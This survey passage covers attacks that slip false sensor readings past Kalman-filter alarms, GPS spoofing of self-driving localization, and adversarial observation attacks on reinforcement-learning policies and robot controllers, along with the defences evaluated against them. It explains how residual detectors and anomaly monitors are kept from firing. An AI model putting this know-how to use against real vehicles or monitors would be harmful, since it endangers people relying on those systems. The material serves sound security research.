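An estimator cannot rule out errors small enough to pass as noise, and an attacker can introduce such errors repeatedly. Whether they add up to a large error before anyone notices depends on the alarm, how the system moves, and which sensors the attacker controls.

### A test on one innovation

The usual alarm is a residual test, which compares the innovation with its predicted size. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) uses the chi-squared test as its benchmark. This test raises an alarm when the normalised innovation squared (NIS) exceeds a limit, and is named after the distribution that the NIS follows when the noise is Gaussian and nothing is wrong. With one sensor and a limit of 9, it flags the same readings that rejection at three standard deviations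 would discard, but the filter still uses them. Gaussian noise alone sets it off in 0.27% of readings.

In the random-walk example, the gain is 0.5 and the innovation has a standard deviation of 2. Suppose a false signal makes the sensor's error grow by 0.5 at every step. The estimate moves by half of each innovation, so it keeps up with the drift once the innovations average 1, which is half their standard deviation. The alarm then fires on about 0.64% of steps instead of 0.27%. After 100 steps, the estimate is off by about 50. The chance of at least one alarm in those steps is 48%, compared with 24% when the sensor works normally, so the operator can infer very little from a single alarm.

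### Adding up small innovations

Each innovation in this example looks normal, but too many of them are positive. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds them up:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{\Delta y_t}{\sqrt{S}} - 0.25\right)$$

The test subtracts 0.25 at each step so that random fluctuations don't accumulate, and it fires when $C_t$ exceeds 8. A second sum does the same for negative innovations. With these settings, the pair gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, as often as the three-standard-deviation test. The table compares the two tests' approximate average waiting times for different rates of drift.

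| False drift per step | Steps to move the estimate by 50 | Wait for an alarm, single-innovation test | Wait for an alarm, cumulative test | Error when the cumulative test fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 370 | 370 | – |
| 0.1 | 500 | 350 | 240 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 200 | 280 | 85 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 155 | 30 | 15 |
| 1 | 50 | 44 | 12 | 12 |

The cumulative test catches the drift of 0.5 after about 30 steps, when the estimate is off by 15. An attacker can slow the drift to 0.1, but then needs 500 steps instead of 100 to move the estimate by 50, and has to control the sensor throughout. The test takes 240 steps on average to catch this slower drift, and by then the estimate is off by about 24. That alarm is also hard to tell from a false alarm, which would have come after 370 steps without an attack. Subtracting less than 0.25 would make the test more sensitive to slow drifts, but slower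 to react to fast ones.

Murguia and Ruths analyse a version that adds up the NIS instead of the signed innovation. It works with any number of sensors and also responds to an increase in noise, but squaring the innovation discards its sign, which is the clearest evidence of a drift. If this version subtracts 1.1 at each step and has the same false-alarm rate, it needs roughly 80 steps to detect the drift of 0.5.

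They also ask how much damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm. In the example, an attacker who knows the filter's prediction can choose each reading so that the innovation stays just below 6. The estimate then moves by almost 3 per step, or almost 300 in 100 steps, and the single-innovation test never fires. The cumulative test on the NIS limits the movement to a little over 110, and the signed test limits it to 33. Anyone who plotted the innovations in this worst case would find them very odd, because normal ones are rarely that large and have both signs.

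Checking only the signs of the innovations can therefore be a useful test. With the drift of 0.5, about 69% of innovations are positive instead of half. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) uses such a test. In one of its simulations, an attack left the alarm rate of a cumulative-sum test on squared residuals unchanged but pushed the sign test's rate outside its normal range.

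### When the hidden error has no limit

How fast a hidden error grows also depends on the motion model. Write $b_t$ for the error that the attack adds to the estimate and $m_t$ for the shift it causes in the average innovation. In one dimension,

$$b_t = F\,b_{t-1} + K\,m_t$$

Suppose the attacker keeps $m_t$ at 1 to avoid the alarm, and the gain is 0.5. If $F = 0.9$, old errors fade and $b_t$ never exceeds 5. In the random walk, where $F = 1$, old errors persist and $b_t$ grows by 0.5 at each step. If $F = 1.1$, old errors grow, so an initial error of 0.5 passes 50 after 49 steps even if the innovations are normal from then on.

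Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker to destabilise a linear system with a Kalman filter while evading the failure detector. (Mo's website notes that one of the paper's proofs is wrong but that the result holds, and links to a sketch of a correct proof.) Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, restate the condition in terms of the eigenvectors of $F$, the directions in which the motion model only stretches or shrinks the state. The hidden error can grow without limit if and only if some direction $v$ satisfies both

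$$Fv = \lambda v \ \text{ with } \lambda \text{ unstable}, \qquad (Hv)_i = 0 \ \text{ for every sensor } i \text{ the attacker does not control}$$

The first part means that an error in this direction doesn't fade. This part has to include $|\lambda| = 1$, as the random walk shows. The second part means that no uncorrupted sensor responds to the error. If one did, its innovations would grow with the error and eventually trigger the alarm.

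The delivery robot meets the condition when an attacker spoofs its satellite receiver, because an error in its position along the street persists and neither the odometer nor the IMU detects it. A designer can prevent this by ensuring that at least one sensor the attacker can't reach measures every direction in which an error would persist. That only rules out unlimited error, though, and a car can leave its lane with an error of less than a metre.

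The attacker also needs to know how the system moves to keep the innovations normal. *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems* (2016) proposes changing the system's dynamics over time in a way the attacker doesn't know. False readings based on an outdated model then no longer match the estimator's predictions, and the paper shows that attacks that would destabilise the system become detectable. A robot's designer can use this only if they can safely change something about how the robot moves or senses.

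### When no detector is enough

These results concern particular tests, and a better test might catch more. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) ask when no detector would work, not even a learned one. Their systems have ordinary sensors and a neural network that interprets camera images. They call an attack $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector's probability of catching it exceeds that detector's false-alarm probability by more than $\epsilon$. The two probabilities are equal for a detector that guesses at random, so no detector can beat guessing by more than $\epsilon$ on such an attack.

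An attack is certain to be $\epsilon$-stealthy if the readings under attack, with distribution $\mathbf{Q}$, are close enough to normal readings, with distribution $\mathbf{P}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{Q}\,\|\,\mathbf{P}) \le \log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$ the limit is 0.01. The drift of 0.5 in the random-walk example adds about 0.125 at every step, so it exceeds the limit immediately. After 100 steps, the sum of the innovations is about five standard deviations from zero, and a detector monitoring the sum would almost certainly detect the drift. To move the estimate by 50 with a constant drift and stay within $\epsilon = 0.1$, an attacker would need about 40,000 steps.

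An attacker who replaces the readings completely isn't bound by this. The attacker could simulate a second wandering object with the same noise and report its readings instead. These would have exactly the same distribution as real readings, so no detector could do better than guessing. The estimate would follow the simulated object, which is typically about 14 away from the real one after 100 steps.

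The attacks that Khazraei and colleagues analyse in 2022 work in a similar way. The controller receives images and sensor readings that fit a false state, such as a car in the middle of its lane. It keeps this false state near the target while the true state moves away. They prove that such attacks exist under certain conditions, which depend on three things:

- **The uncontrolled system.** The faster it would move away from its target without control, the less time the attacker needs and the more likely the attack is to succeed. An inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a motor balances it, is their main example.
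- **The controlled system.** The faster the controller brings the system back to its target, the easier it is to hide the attack. The start of an attack causes a small mismatch in the readings, and a good controller removes it quickly.
- **What the attacker knows.** An attacker with a very accurate estimate of the true state can bring $\epsilon$ as close to zero as it likes. One who knows only the equations of motion faces a trade-off in a non-linear system, because a larger deviation is harder to hide. In a linear system, the attacker doesn't need the state estimate.

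Larger errors in the perception network weaken the attacker's guarantee, because the errors also change with the false state. But they are a poor defence, since they also make the system drive or balance worse when nobody is attacking it.

In this theory, the attacker must be very powerful, able to replace whole images with ones that show the scene from the false state and to falsify the ordinary sensors to match. Khazraei and colleagues think this may be impossible with physical spoofing and would require access to the camera's software or its connection to the controller. They prove that suitable images exist but don't show how to produce them. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable.

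In the pendulum simulation, the attacks drove the rod into the unsafe region. When the estimate of the state was accurate enough, the residuals stayed near their normal level. The simulation used an ordinary chi-squared test as its detector, so the claim about all detectors depends on the proof.

### How fusion came to favour the false source

A real attacker may control only one source, in which case the other sensors pull the estimate back. Engineers widely expected this to protect self-driving cars from GPS spoofing. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested that expectation on the localization software of Baidu's Apollo, which uses a Kalman filter to combine GPS, an IMU and laser scans matched to a map, and a chi-squared test to reject outliers.

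The researchers first searched for the most harmful false GPS positions in many ten-second windows of a real drive. In 76% of the windows, even the most harmful positions could not shift the estimate by 0.895 m, the amount needed to take a car off a local road. The outlier test limited the shift from the first false position to about 6 cm, and the laser scanner corrected the estimate five times before the next GPS reading arrived. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the false positions could not shift the estimate by more than 7.6 cm in any window.

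But in 14% of the real windows, the error exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially. These were mostly periods when both the filter and the laser scanner reported high uncertainty. The filter then gave GPS a high gain, which moved the estimate towards the false position. Once the estimate had moved far enough, the filter rejected the correct laser positions as outliers. For example, if the estimate and the laser position each have a reported error of 0.1 m, the usual limit on the difference between them is 0.28 m, so an estimate that is 0.3 m off makes the test reject a correct laser reading. After that, only the false GPS positions adjust the estimate. The airliners' flight computers rejected real radio beacons in a similar way, because they were using a false position.

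In an attack called FusionRipper, the attacker waits for such a period and then increases the false offset. On six recorded drives, attacks that could last two minutes had success rates of at least 97% for pushing the car off the road and at least 91.3% for pushing it into the opposite lane. The attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. These figures use the best attack settings for each drive, chosen with hindsight. When the attacker had to choose the settings beforehand, the average success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The tests fed false GPS positions into recorded sensor data and didn't include a real radio attack on a moving car. They also assumed that an attacker driving behind the car could track its position accurately.

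### What later defences found

The attack succeeded because no sensor outside the fusion checked the car's position in its lane. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) added such a check with a camera that detects lane markings. Its system, LD³, compares the camera's measurement of the car's sideways position in the lane with the fused estimate, and stops the car in its lane if the two disagree. Apollo's localization didn't use the lane markings, so the false GPS positions could not influence the camera's measurement.

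On recorded drives, LD³ detected every attack and gave no false alarms. It also safely stopped a full-size test vehicle. A method developed for drones and small robots, which predicts movement from control commands, did little better than random guessing on the same task. Cars are harder to model at high speed and on bends, and smaller errors matter.

With LD³ in place, an attacker who knew the whole defence and tried to stay below its alarm threshold could still shift the car, but not far enough to reach the attacker's goal. Lane markings are missing at most junctions, but an attacker using FusionRipper can't choose where a vulnerable period occurs, and only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal where there were no markings. The tests did not include simultaneous attacks on GPS and the camera. Lane markings also give almost no information about how far along the road the car is,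 so detecting a false position in that direction would need another check.

Several studies from 2026 try to detect false positions that look plausible individually. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare the distance between successive satellite positions with the movement measured by the car's own sensors. They then use liquid neural networks, a type of recurrent network, to assess how the mismatch develops. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) also treats a weak but persistent mismatch as evidence that builds up. These detectors resemble the cumulative-sum test but replace its fixed sum with a learned rule. They can detect a growing offset, but a constant offset that was already there causes no mismatch in movement.

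*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a sophisticated spoofer can evade fusion filters if the false path fits both the car's real movements and the road network. It therefore proposes comparing manoeuvres as well as distances. If the satellite positions show a left turn, the camera images and the car's own sensors should show one too. This makes spoofing harder, but a false path with the same turns on a parallel street could still pass the check.

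### Attacks learned from data

The classical theory assumes the attacker knows the equations of motion and the filter. In 2021, Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues examined whether neural networks could learn to produce stealthy false readings for non-linear systems. Training rewarded the networks for increasing the estimation error and penalised them for large residuals. The attacker needed prior access to the system or a copy of it, including the filter's internal values. During the attack, both types of network used the sensor readings, and one also used the filter's latest estimate.

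In 100 simulated runs with an inverted pendulum, both types of attack always made the pendulum fall over after enough training, and a chi-squared test set to a 1% false-alarm rate didn't detect them. An attack based on a linear approximation of the pendulum worked only for small angles. After the longest training, both types also moved a simulated car 10 m sideways in every run by falsifying only its measured sideways position and heading. In a more realistic driving simulator, they falsified only the satellite position and caused collisions on routes that weren't in the training data. The residuals rose sharply only when the car hit something.

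ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, needed far less information. Their attacker knows nothing about the vehicle's equations, its filter or its alarms, but can read messages on the car's internal network and change one of them, the reported sideways position. It learns a linear prediction model from recordings of normal driving. The recordings have to match the conditions during the attack.

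In a simulated lane change, the attack moved the car 1.25 m from its intended path, and 0.9 m was enough to take it out of the lane. The car was outside the lane for 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds under attack. An attacker with the complete model achieved practically the same result, so keeping the design secret gave no protection in this case. The results are averages over three runs of a light vehicle travelling at 20 km/h.

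Seven monitors, including five learned ones, checked for the attack, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate. None fired on more than 2.4% of readings, and the chi-squared test fired on only 0.3%. None was a cumulative-sum test. The simulation produced a reading every millisecond, so a 2.4% rate is about 230 alarms in 9.6 seconds, compared with about 96 at the 1% rate. If the alarms were independent, chance would almost never produce that many, and counting them would have exposed the attack. But alarms from learned monitors tend to cluster, and the manoeuvre was new to the monitors, so part of the excess may have been unrelated to the attack.

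## How should a policy act when the state it observes may be false?

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have no separate state estimator. Such an agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns which ones earn the most reward. The result is a policy, typically a neural network that maps each observation directly to an action. This network computes no innovation or covariance, so a designer who expects false observations has to change how the policy chooses actions.

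### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and earns a reward $R$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

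*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an adversary to this model. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and shows the policy a false one from a permitted set $B(s)$, for example all states within a certain distance of $s$. The policy chooses its action based on the false state, but the next state depends on that action and the true state. For example, a car with a false GPS reading steers as if it were at the false position, but it moves from its real one.

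For a policy that takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|\hat{s})$ when it observes $\hat{s}$, the worst-case return from state $s$ is

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

The false state $\hat{s}$ appears only in the policy, while the motion and the reward depend on the true state.

### A fork in the corridor

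Suppose a robot reaches a fork where one path is clear and the other is blocked. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the clear path and 0 for taking the blocked one, and then the task ends. A sensor reports which path is clear, but an adversary can make the sensor report either one.

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot goes left when the sensor reports "left clear", and $q$ the probability that it goes left when the sensor reports "right clear". The adversary knows both numbers and picks the report that is worse for the robot, so the robot's average reward is $\min(p,q)$ if the left is clear and $1-\max(p,q)$ if the right is clear.

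| Policy | Left is clear | Right is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sensor ($p=1$, $q=0$) | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random ($p=q=½$) | ½ | ½ |
| Always go left ($p=q=1$) | 1 | 0 |
| Always go right ($p=q=0$) | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary decision process has a policy that is at least as good as every other policy in every state, but this problem does not. Such a policy would have to earn 1 in both states, because "always go left" earns 1 when the left is clear and "always go right" earns 1 when the right is clear. The two entries in any row add up to $1-|p-q|$, which is never more than 1. The designer therefore has to decide which state matters more.

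The example also shows that randomness can help. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy without any, but here no policy that always gives the same answer to the same report earns at least ½ in both states. Zhang and colleagues prove both points with a three-state example, in which the policy that is optimal without an adversary earns 100 normally and 0 under attack, while random choice earns 50 either way. (The transitions and rewards printed in the paper don't match each other, but the fork leads to the same conclusions.)

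Choosing at random ignores a sensor that may be accurate. If an adversary is present with probability $\alpha$ and always lies, following the sensor earns $1-\alpha$ on average, which is more than the ½ from choosing at random whenever $\alpha$ is below ½. The worst-case policy is therefore right only if attacks are common or a wrong action is very harmful.

The adversary has an advantage because it chooses what the sensor reports after the policy is fixed. If the adversary always reversed the report, a robot that knew this could assume the opposite of each report and earn 1 in both states. But an adversary that noticed this could leave the sensor alone.

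### Penalising changes of action

In most situations, a small change in the observation calls for only a small change in action, unlike at the fork, where it calls for the opposite action. For example, a walking robot that leans 2° needs nearly the same leg movements as one that leans 2.1°, so a policy that responds very differently to the two is needlessly fragile.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an adversary can lower the return by at most

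$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $D$ is the most that a permitted falsification can change the probability of any set of actions. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the return can never exceed 100, and the bound only rules out a total loss if $D$ is below about 0.005. Its main use is to suggest what training should penalise.

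For a policy that outputs an average action $\mu(s)$ and adds random noise with covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)$$

At each training step, the software takes a batch of states the agent has visited. For each state, it searches for the permitted falsification that changes the action most, then adjusts the network to reduce that change while still increasing the reward. Instead of searching, it can calculate limits that the network's output can't exceed for any observation in $B(s)$, and these limits sometimes give a guarantee.

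In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an ordinary agent's score fell from 21 to −21 when an attacker could change each pixel's brightness by 1/255 of its range. An agent trained with the penalty kept its score of 21, and the limits proved that no change of that size could have altered any of its actions in the test games. In RoadRunner, the limits proved this for only 48% of actions.

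Zhang and colleagues tested both policies on a simulated humanoid robot, with an adversary that could shift each state variable by up to 0.075 in normalised units. Under the strongest attack they tried, the ordinary policy's return fell from 5,271 to 884. The return of the policy with the penalty fell from 6,624 to 6,074.

Training the agent on attacked observations is simpler, but it mostly failed. A simulated one-legged robot normally earned a reward of 3,168. After training with attacks on half of its steps, it earned only 174, even when tested without attacks.

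### Training against a learned adversary

That failure may depend on the attacks used, so it doesn't rule out training against attacks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary decision process. The adversary's action is the false state it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore train the adversary too, by running the policy without access to its internals.

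These learned attacks were much stronger than earlier ones. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the best earlier attack reduced an ordinary policy's return from 5,687 to 268, which roughly means the robot stopped moving. The learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

The defence first freezes the policy and trains the adversary against it for one round, then freezes the adversary and trains the policy on the falsified observations. It repeats these two steps until training ends. While the adversary is frozen, the policy faces a fixed but misleading sensor, and past observations can reveal the true state. The policy therefore uses a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network, to remember them.

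The table shows returns without an attack and under the most damaging of hundreds of adversaries. The number after each robot's name is the most an adversary may shift a state variable, in normalised units. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and report the one with median robustness.

| Policy | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Ant (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
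| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| With memory only | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| With action-change penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| Learned adversary | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
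| Learned adversary, memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory alone gave hardly any protection, and on HalfCheetah the policy with memory did worse under attack than the one without. Its training included no false observations, so it was not rewarded for checking one observation against the next. When policies were trained against a learned adversary, adding memory improved the worst result on all four robots.

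The penalty and the adversary address different weaknesses. The penalty corrects a network that overreacts to tiny changes, which seems to matter most on Ant, whose state has 111 variables for an attacker to shift. Training against an adversary can also correct a policy whose plan is risky when its position is uncertain, such as a route right next to a trap. Combining the two gave the best worst-case result on every task, but the Hopper policy still lost almost half of its return.

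These figures measure how well a policy performs against known attacks. The penalty-trained Ant policy earned 3,412 under the strongest attack from 2020 and 2,511 under the learned one, and a stronger attack might lower its reward further. The 2021 tests did not cover the humanoid result.

### Acting for the worst state that is still possible

A policy with an LSTM may learn to infer the true state from past observations, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) makes this step explicit by having the agent keep a set of states it might be in. The agent also learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the return it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

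Suppose a robot's position reading can be wrong by at most 2 m. If the sensor reads 50 m, the robot is between 48 and 52 m. After it drives exactly 1 m forward, it must be between 49 and 53 m. The next reading is 53.5 m, which allows 51.5 to 55.5 m. Only positions from 51.5 to 53 m fit both ranges, so these form the new set. This is the predict-and-correct cycle of a Kalman filter, except that it tracks a set of possible positions instead of a mean and covariance. If no position fits both ranges, either the sensor was wrong by more than 2 m or the motion model is wrong.

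The agent then chooses the action whose worst outcome over the set $M_t$ is best:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \min_{s \in M_t} Q(s,a)$$

This approach handles bias differently from the robust filters described earlier, which eventually adopt a persistent false reading. If the position sensor always reads 2 m too high, the set stays 4 m wide and the true position stays at its edge. The robot never detects the bias, but it keeps far enough from a drop to be safe at every position in the set.

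The rule works well when some action is acceptable in all the possible states. At the fork, both turns have a worst outcome of 0, so the rule doesn't favour either. Because it doesn't randomise, it also can't guarantee the ½ that a random choice earns. If the robot could also stop and earn 0.6 in either state, the rule would make it stop.

Pessimism can also make the agent overly cautious, because it may guard against a state $2\epsilon$ away from the true one. The observation may be a distance $\epsilon$ from the true state, and the worst state in the set may be another $\epsilon$ beyond the observation.

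For all but the simplest states, the set of possible true states is too complicated to calculate. Sun and Zheng approximate it with a recurrent network that maintains several weighted guesses, like a particle filter, and turns each into a predicted state. The agent then chooses its action for the worst case among these predictions.

When its observations are images, the agent uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones in small steps. An image with a little adversarial noise in every pixel almost never matches anything the game could display. The agent adds more noise, runs the cleaning process several times to produce slightly different clean images, and plans for the worst case among them.

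In a simulated grid where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb, an attacker could shift the observed position by up to 0.5. Under a standard gradient-based attack, the ordinary agent's return fell from 157 to −53, and an agent trained with the action-change penalty got −100. Sun and Zheng's agent got 176. Most falsified positions in this grid are possible positions, so the policy has to infer the agent's true position and can't just ignore small differences.

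In Pong, under a learned attack that could change pixels by up to 15/255, the penalty-trained agent scored −20. Sun and Zheng's agent scored 19.3 under the attack and 19.9 without it, short of the maximum of 21. Each score is an average over only ten games.

The two parts of the method contribute unequally. In the grid, acting for the worst case without the belief network scored −71, the belief network alone scored 46, and the two together scored 176. In Pong, cleaning the images already scored 18.8, so acting for the worst case added almost nothing.

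In the game Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road, one of the competing agents did better when the attack was stronger. It had learned to walk forward whatever it observed, which earns about 21 of a possible 34 points. Like the robot that always goes left, it didn't use its sensor, so false observations couldn't change its actions.

### False images that look real

All these defences assume that a falsified image differs from the true one by a limited amount of noise. Such noise rarely changes what an image shows. For example, a 15/255 change to a driving scene is visible but does not move the pedestrians.

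*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) examined attacks that change the content of what the agent sees. The attacks use a diffusion model to generate realistic frames that lead the policy to a bad action. One version edits the true scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other continues from its own earlier false frames, so the agent sees a consistent journey that isn't happening, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

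The table shows average scores over ten runs for the two strongest defences tested. Scores before the slash are for Sun and Zheng's method, and scores after it are for DMBP, which uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true state from recent observations. AirSim is a driving simulator.

| Environment | Undefended agent, no attack | Scene edited in every frame | Scene edited in a quarter of frames | Imaginary journey |
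|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.6 / −14.0 | −9.2 / −9.8 | −21.0 / −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 28.0 / 31.0 | 10.6 / 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −116 / −185 | 64.0 / 65.4 | −303 / −302 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 18.8 / 20.8 | 17.8 / 22.8 | 4.8 / 6.2 |

The diffusion-based defences fail because the false frame looks like a valid one, so the cleaning process has nothing to remove. They then build the set of possible states around the false scene and leave out the true one, so acting for the worst state in that set gives no protection. In Freeway, both agents would have scored higher against the imaginary journey by ignoring the screen and walking forward.

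Sun and colleagues claim that their attack lowers rewards by more than half, which is true in many of the tests but not all. When they edited only a quarter of the frames, both defended agents kept most of their score in Freeway and Doom. They also tested an imaginary journey "at a quarter of steps" and got similarly severe results, but in that version the other frames were also false, just not chosen to mislead.

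They report that an anomaly detector rated their frames as less unusual than frames with pixel noise. This is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because they used the same detector to guide frame generation. They also acknowledge that an edited scene can conflict with earlier frames when an object suddenly disappears, and that an imaginary journey drifts so far from reality that a single true frame would expose it. No attack they compared did all three of the following: change the meaning of the scene, match earlier frames and stay close to reality.

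The attacker must also see the true state in real time, know the policy and its defences, and be able to replace whole images before the policy receives them. In 2022, Khazraei and colleagues analysed perception-based control and proved that images consistent with a false state exist, but they didn't show how to produce them. The imaginary journeys come close to producing such images, at least for games and a driving simulator.

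### A walking robot and three degrees of error

Much smaller errors in the observed state can matter on a physical robot if they coincide with other difficulties. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a learned walking controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. A team had used this controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in difficult underground terrain, and it rarely failed in practice. Like many vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands, the controller takes the robot's reported body state as an input.

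The attack falsified the robot's estimated orientation by up to 3° about each axis. This is realistic, since the robot's own state estimator was at times wrong by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor. The adversary could also change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and the commanded turning rate by up to 0.5 rad/s, and in simulation it could push the feet with up to 15 N. The adversary was trained with reinforcement learning, under limits that kept its signals as smooth as real estimation errors.

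False orientation readings combined with hostile commands made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, in simulation and in reality, where an early stop prevented damage. When Shi and colleagues scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up. But they don't seem to have trained a new adversary for that limit, and one might still have toppled the robot. In simulation, the search found no way to topple it with orientation errors, commands or pushes alone, but any two together were enough, so testing each separately would have missed the problem.

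Random testing would probably have missed it too. On a simpler walking controller, four standard tests with pushes of up to 100 N caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary within the same limit made the robot fall every time.

In the state-adversarial decision process, the adversary's goal is to minimise the agent's return. When Shi and colleagues used that goal, the adversary made the robot follow its commands badly but didn't make it fall, because a fall ended the episode with a reward of zero and poor walking could leave the agent with less. They had to reward the adversary for causing a fall. A policy that keeps a high worst-case return is therefore not necessarily safe, unless its reward function makes accidents the worst outcome.

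To repair the controller, they continued its training with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary instead of random disturbances. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the robot even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and tracking accuracy changed by less than 0.01 m/s. But a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists. In an earlier test on the simpler controller, training against pushes from one side had left it vulnerable to pushes from the other.

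### When readings are missing

A missing reading is easier to handle than a false one if the agent knows it is missing. In the random-walk example, a Kalman filter that loses every second reading predicts twice before each correction, and its average error variance rises from 1 to about 1.7. A learned policy needs memory to do something similar.

The available evidence is limited. *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025), a student project report, tested three versions of a policy on a simulated robot arm, where each observation had a fixed probability of being replaced with zeros. One version used an LSTM, one used a simpler recurrent network called a state-space model, and one had no memory. The table shows their success rates with all, 80% and 50% of observations.

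| Task | State-space model | LSTM | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 95 / 45 / 9% | 51 / 27 / 5% | 46 / 24 / 1% |
| Press a handle | 82 / 62 / 7% | 48 / 28 / 3% | 39 / 20 / 1% |
| Close a drawer | 54 / 58 / 62% | 72 / 72 / 66% | 64 / 55 / 37% |

Noronha and Liang summarise this as keeping up to 80% of peak performance with half the observations. That summary fits only the drawer task, which seems to need little up-to-date information, since even the policy without memory often succeeded. On the other two tasks, every policy failed almost completely. Memory helped somewhat at intermediate rates, though the state-space model already had much of its lead when no observations were missing.

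The training may explain the poor results. Noronha and Liang describe varying the share of missing observations during training, but they also list this as future work, so the networks may have had little practice with gaps. Their test also removed each observation independently, so even at a 50% removal rate, the chance of losing ten given steps in a row was about one in a thousand. A robot in a tunnel loses its satellite signal for far longer than ten steps.

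When observations stop, an agent with a world model, such as the recurrent state-space model described earlier, can continue from its predicted state until they return, just as it does when it simulates the future. The prediction would drift from the true state in the meantime, and how far it could drift before the policy failed would depend on the task. The *MEMBOT* tests did not include such an agent. Even if it succeeded with missing observations, it might not handle false ones, because it would use a false image to correct its prediction as if the image were real.

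## Do current robot policies depend on their reported body state?

The walking controller in the DARPA tests had to rely on its reported orientation because it could not see its own body. A vision-language-action model controlling a robot arm can usually see the arm through its cameras. It can infer the hand's position from the images, the joint sensors or both, and training does not determine which it uses. A false joint reading may therefore ruin the task or make no difference.

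### How the body state reaches the network

Proprioception for an arm usually means either the joint angles or the position and orientation of the hand, plus how far the gripper is open. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to feed these numbers to the network. The model π0.5 rounds each number to one of 256 levels and writes the result into the text prompt, next to the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT projects the numbers into a vector and adds it to the sequence of image and word tokens. GR00T N1 sends a similar vector straight to the part of the network that generates actions. Other models receive no body state.

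Zhao and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 that differed mainly in whether and how they received the robot's reported body state. On 45 short kitchen tasks in simulation, the version without the state succeeded in 54.6% of attempts, and the five versions with it succeeded in 55.7% to 57.7%. Only the 3.1-point gain of the version that received the state as text was statistically distinguishable from zero.

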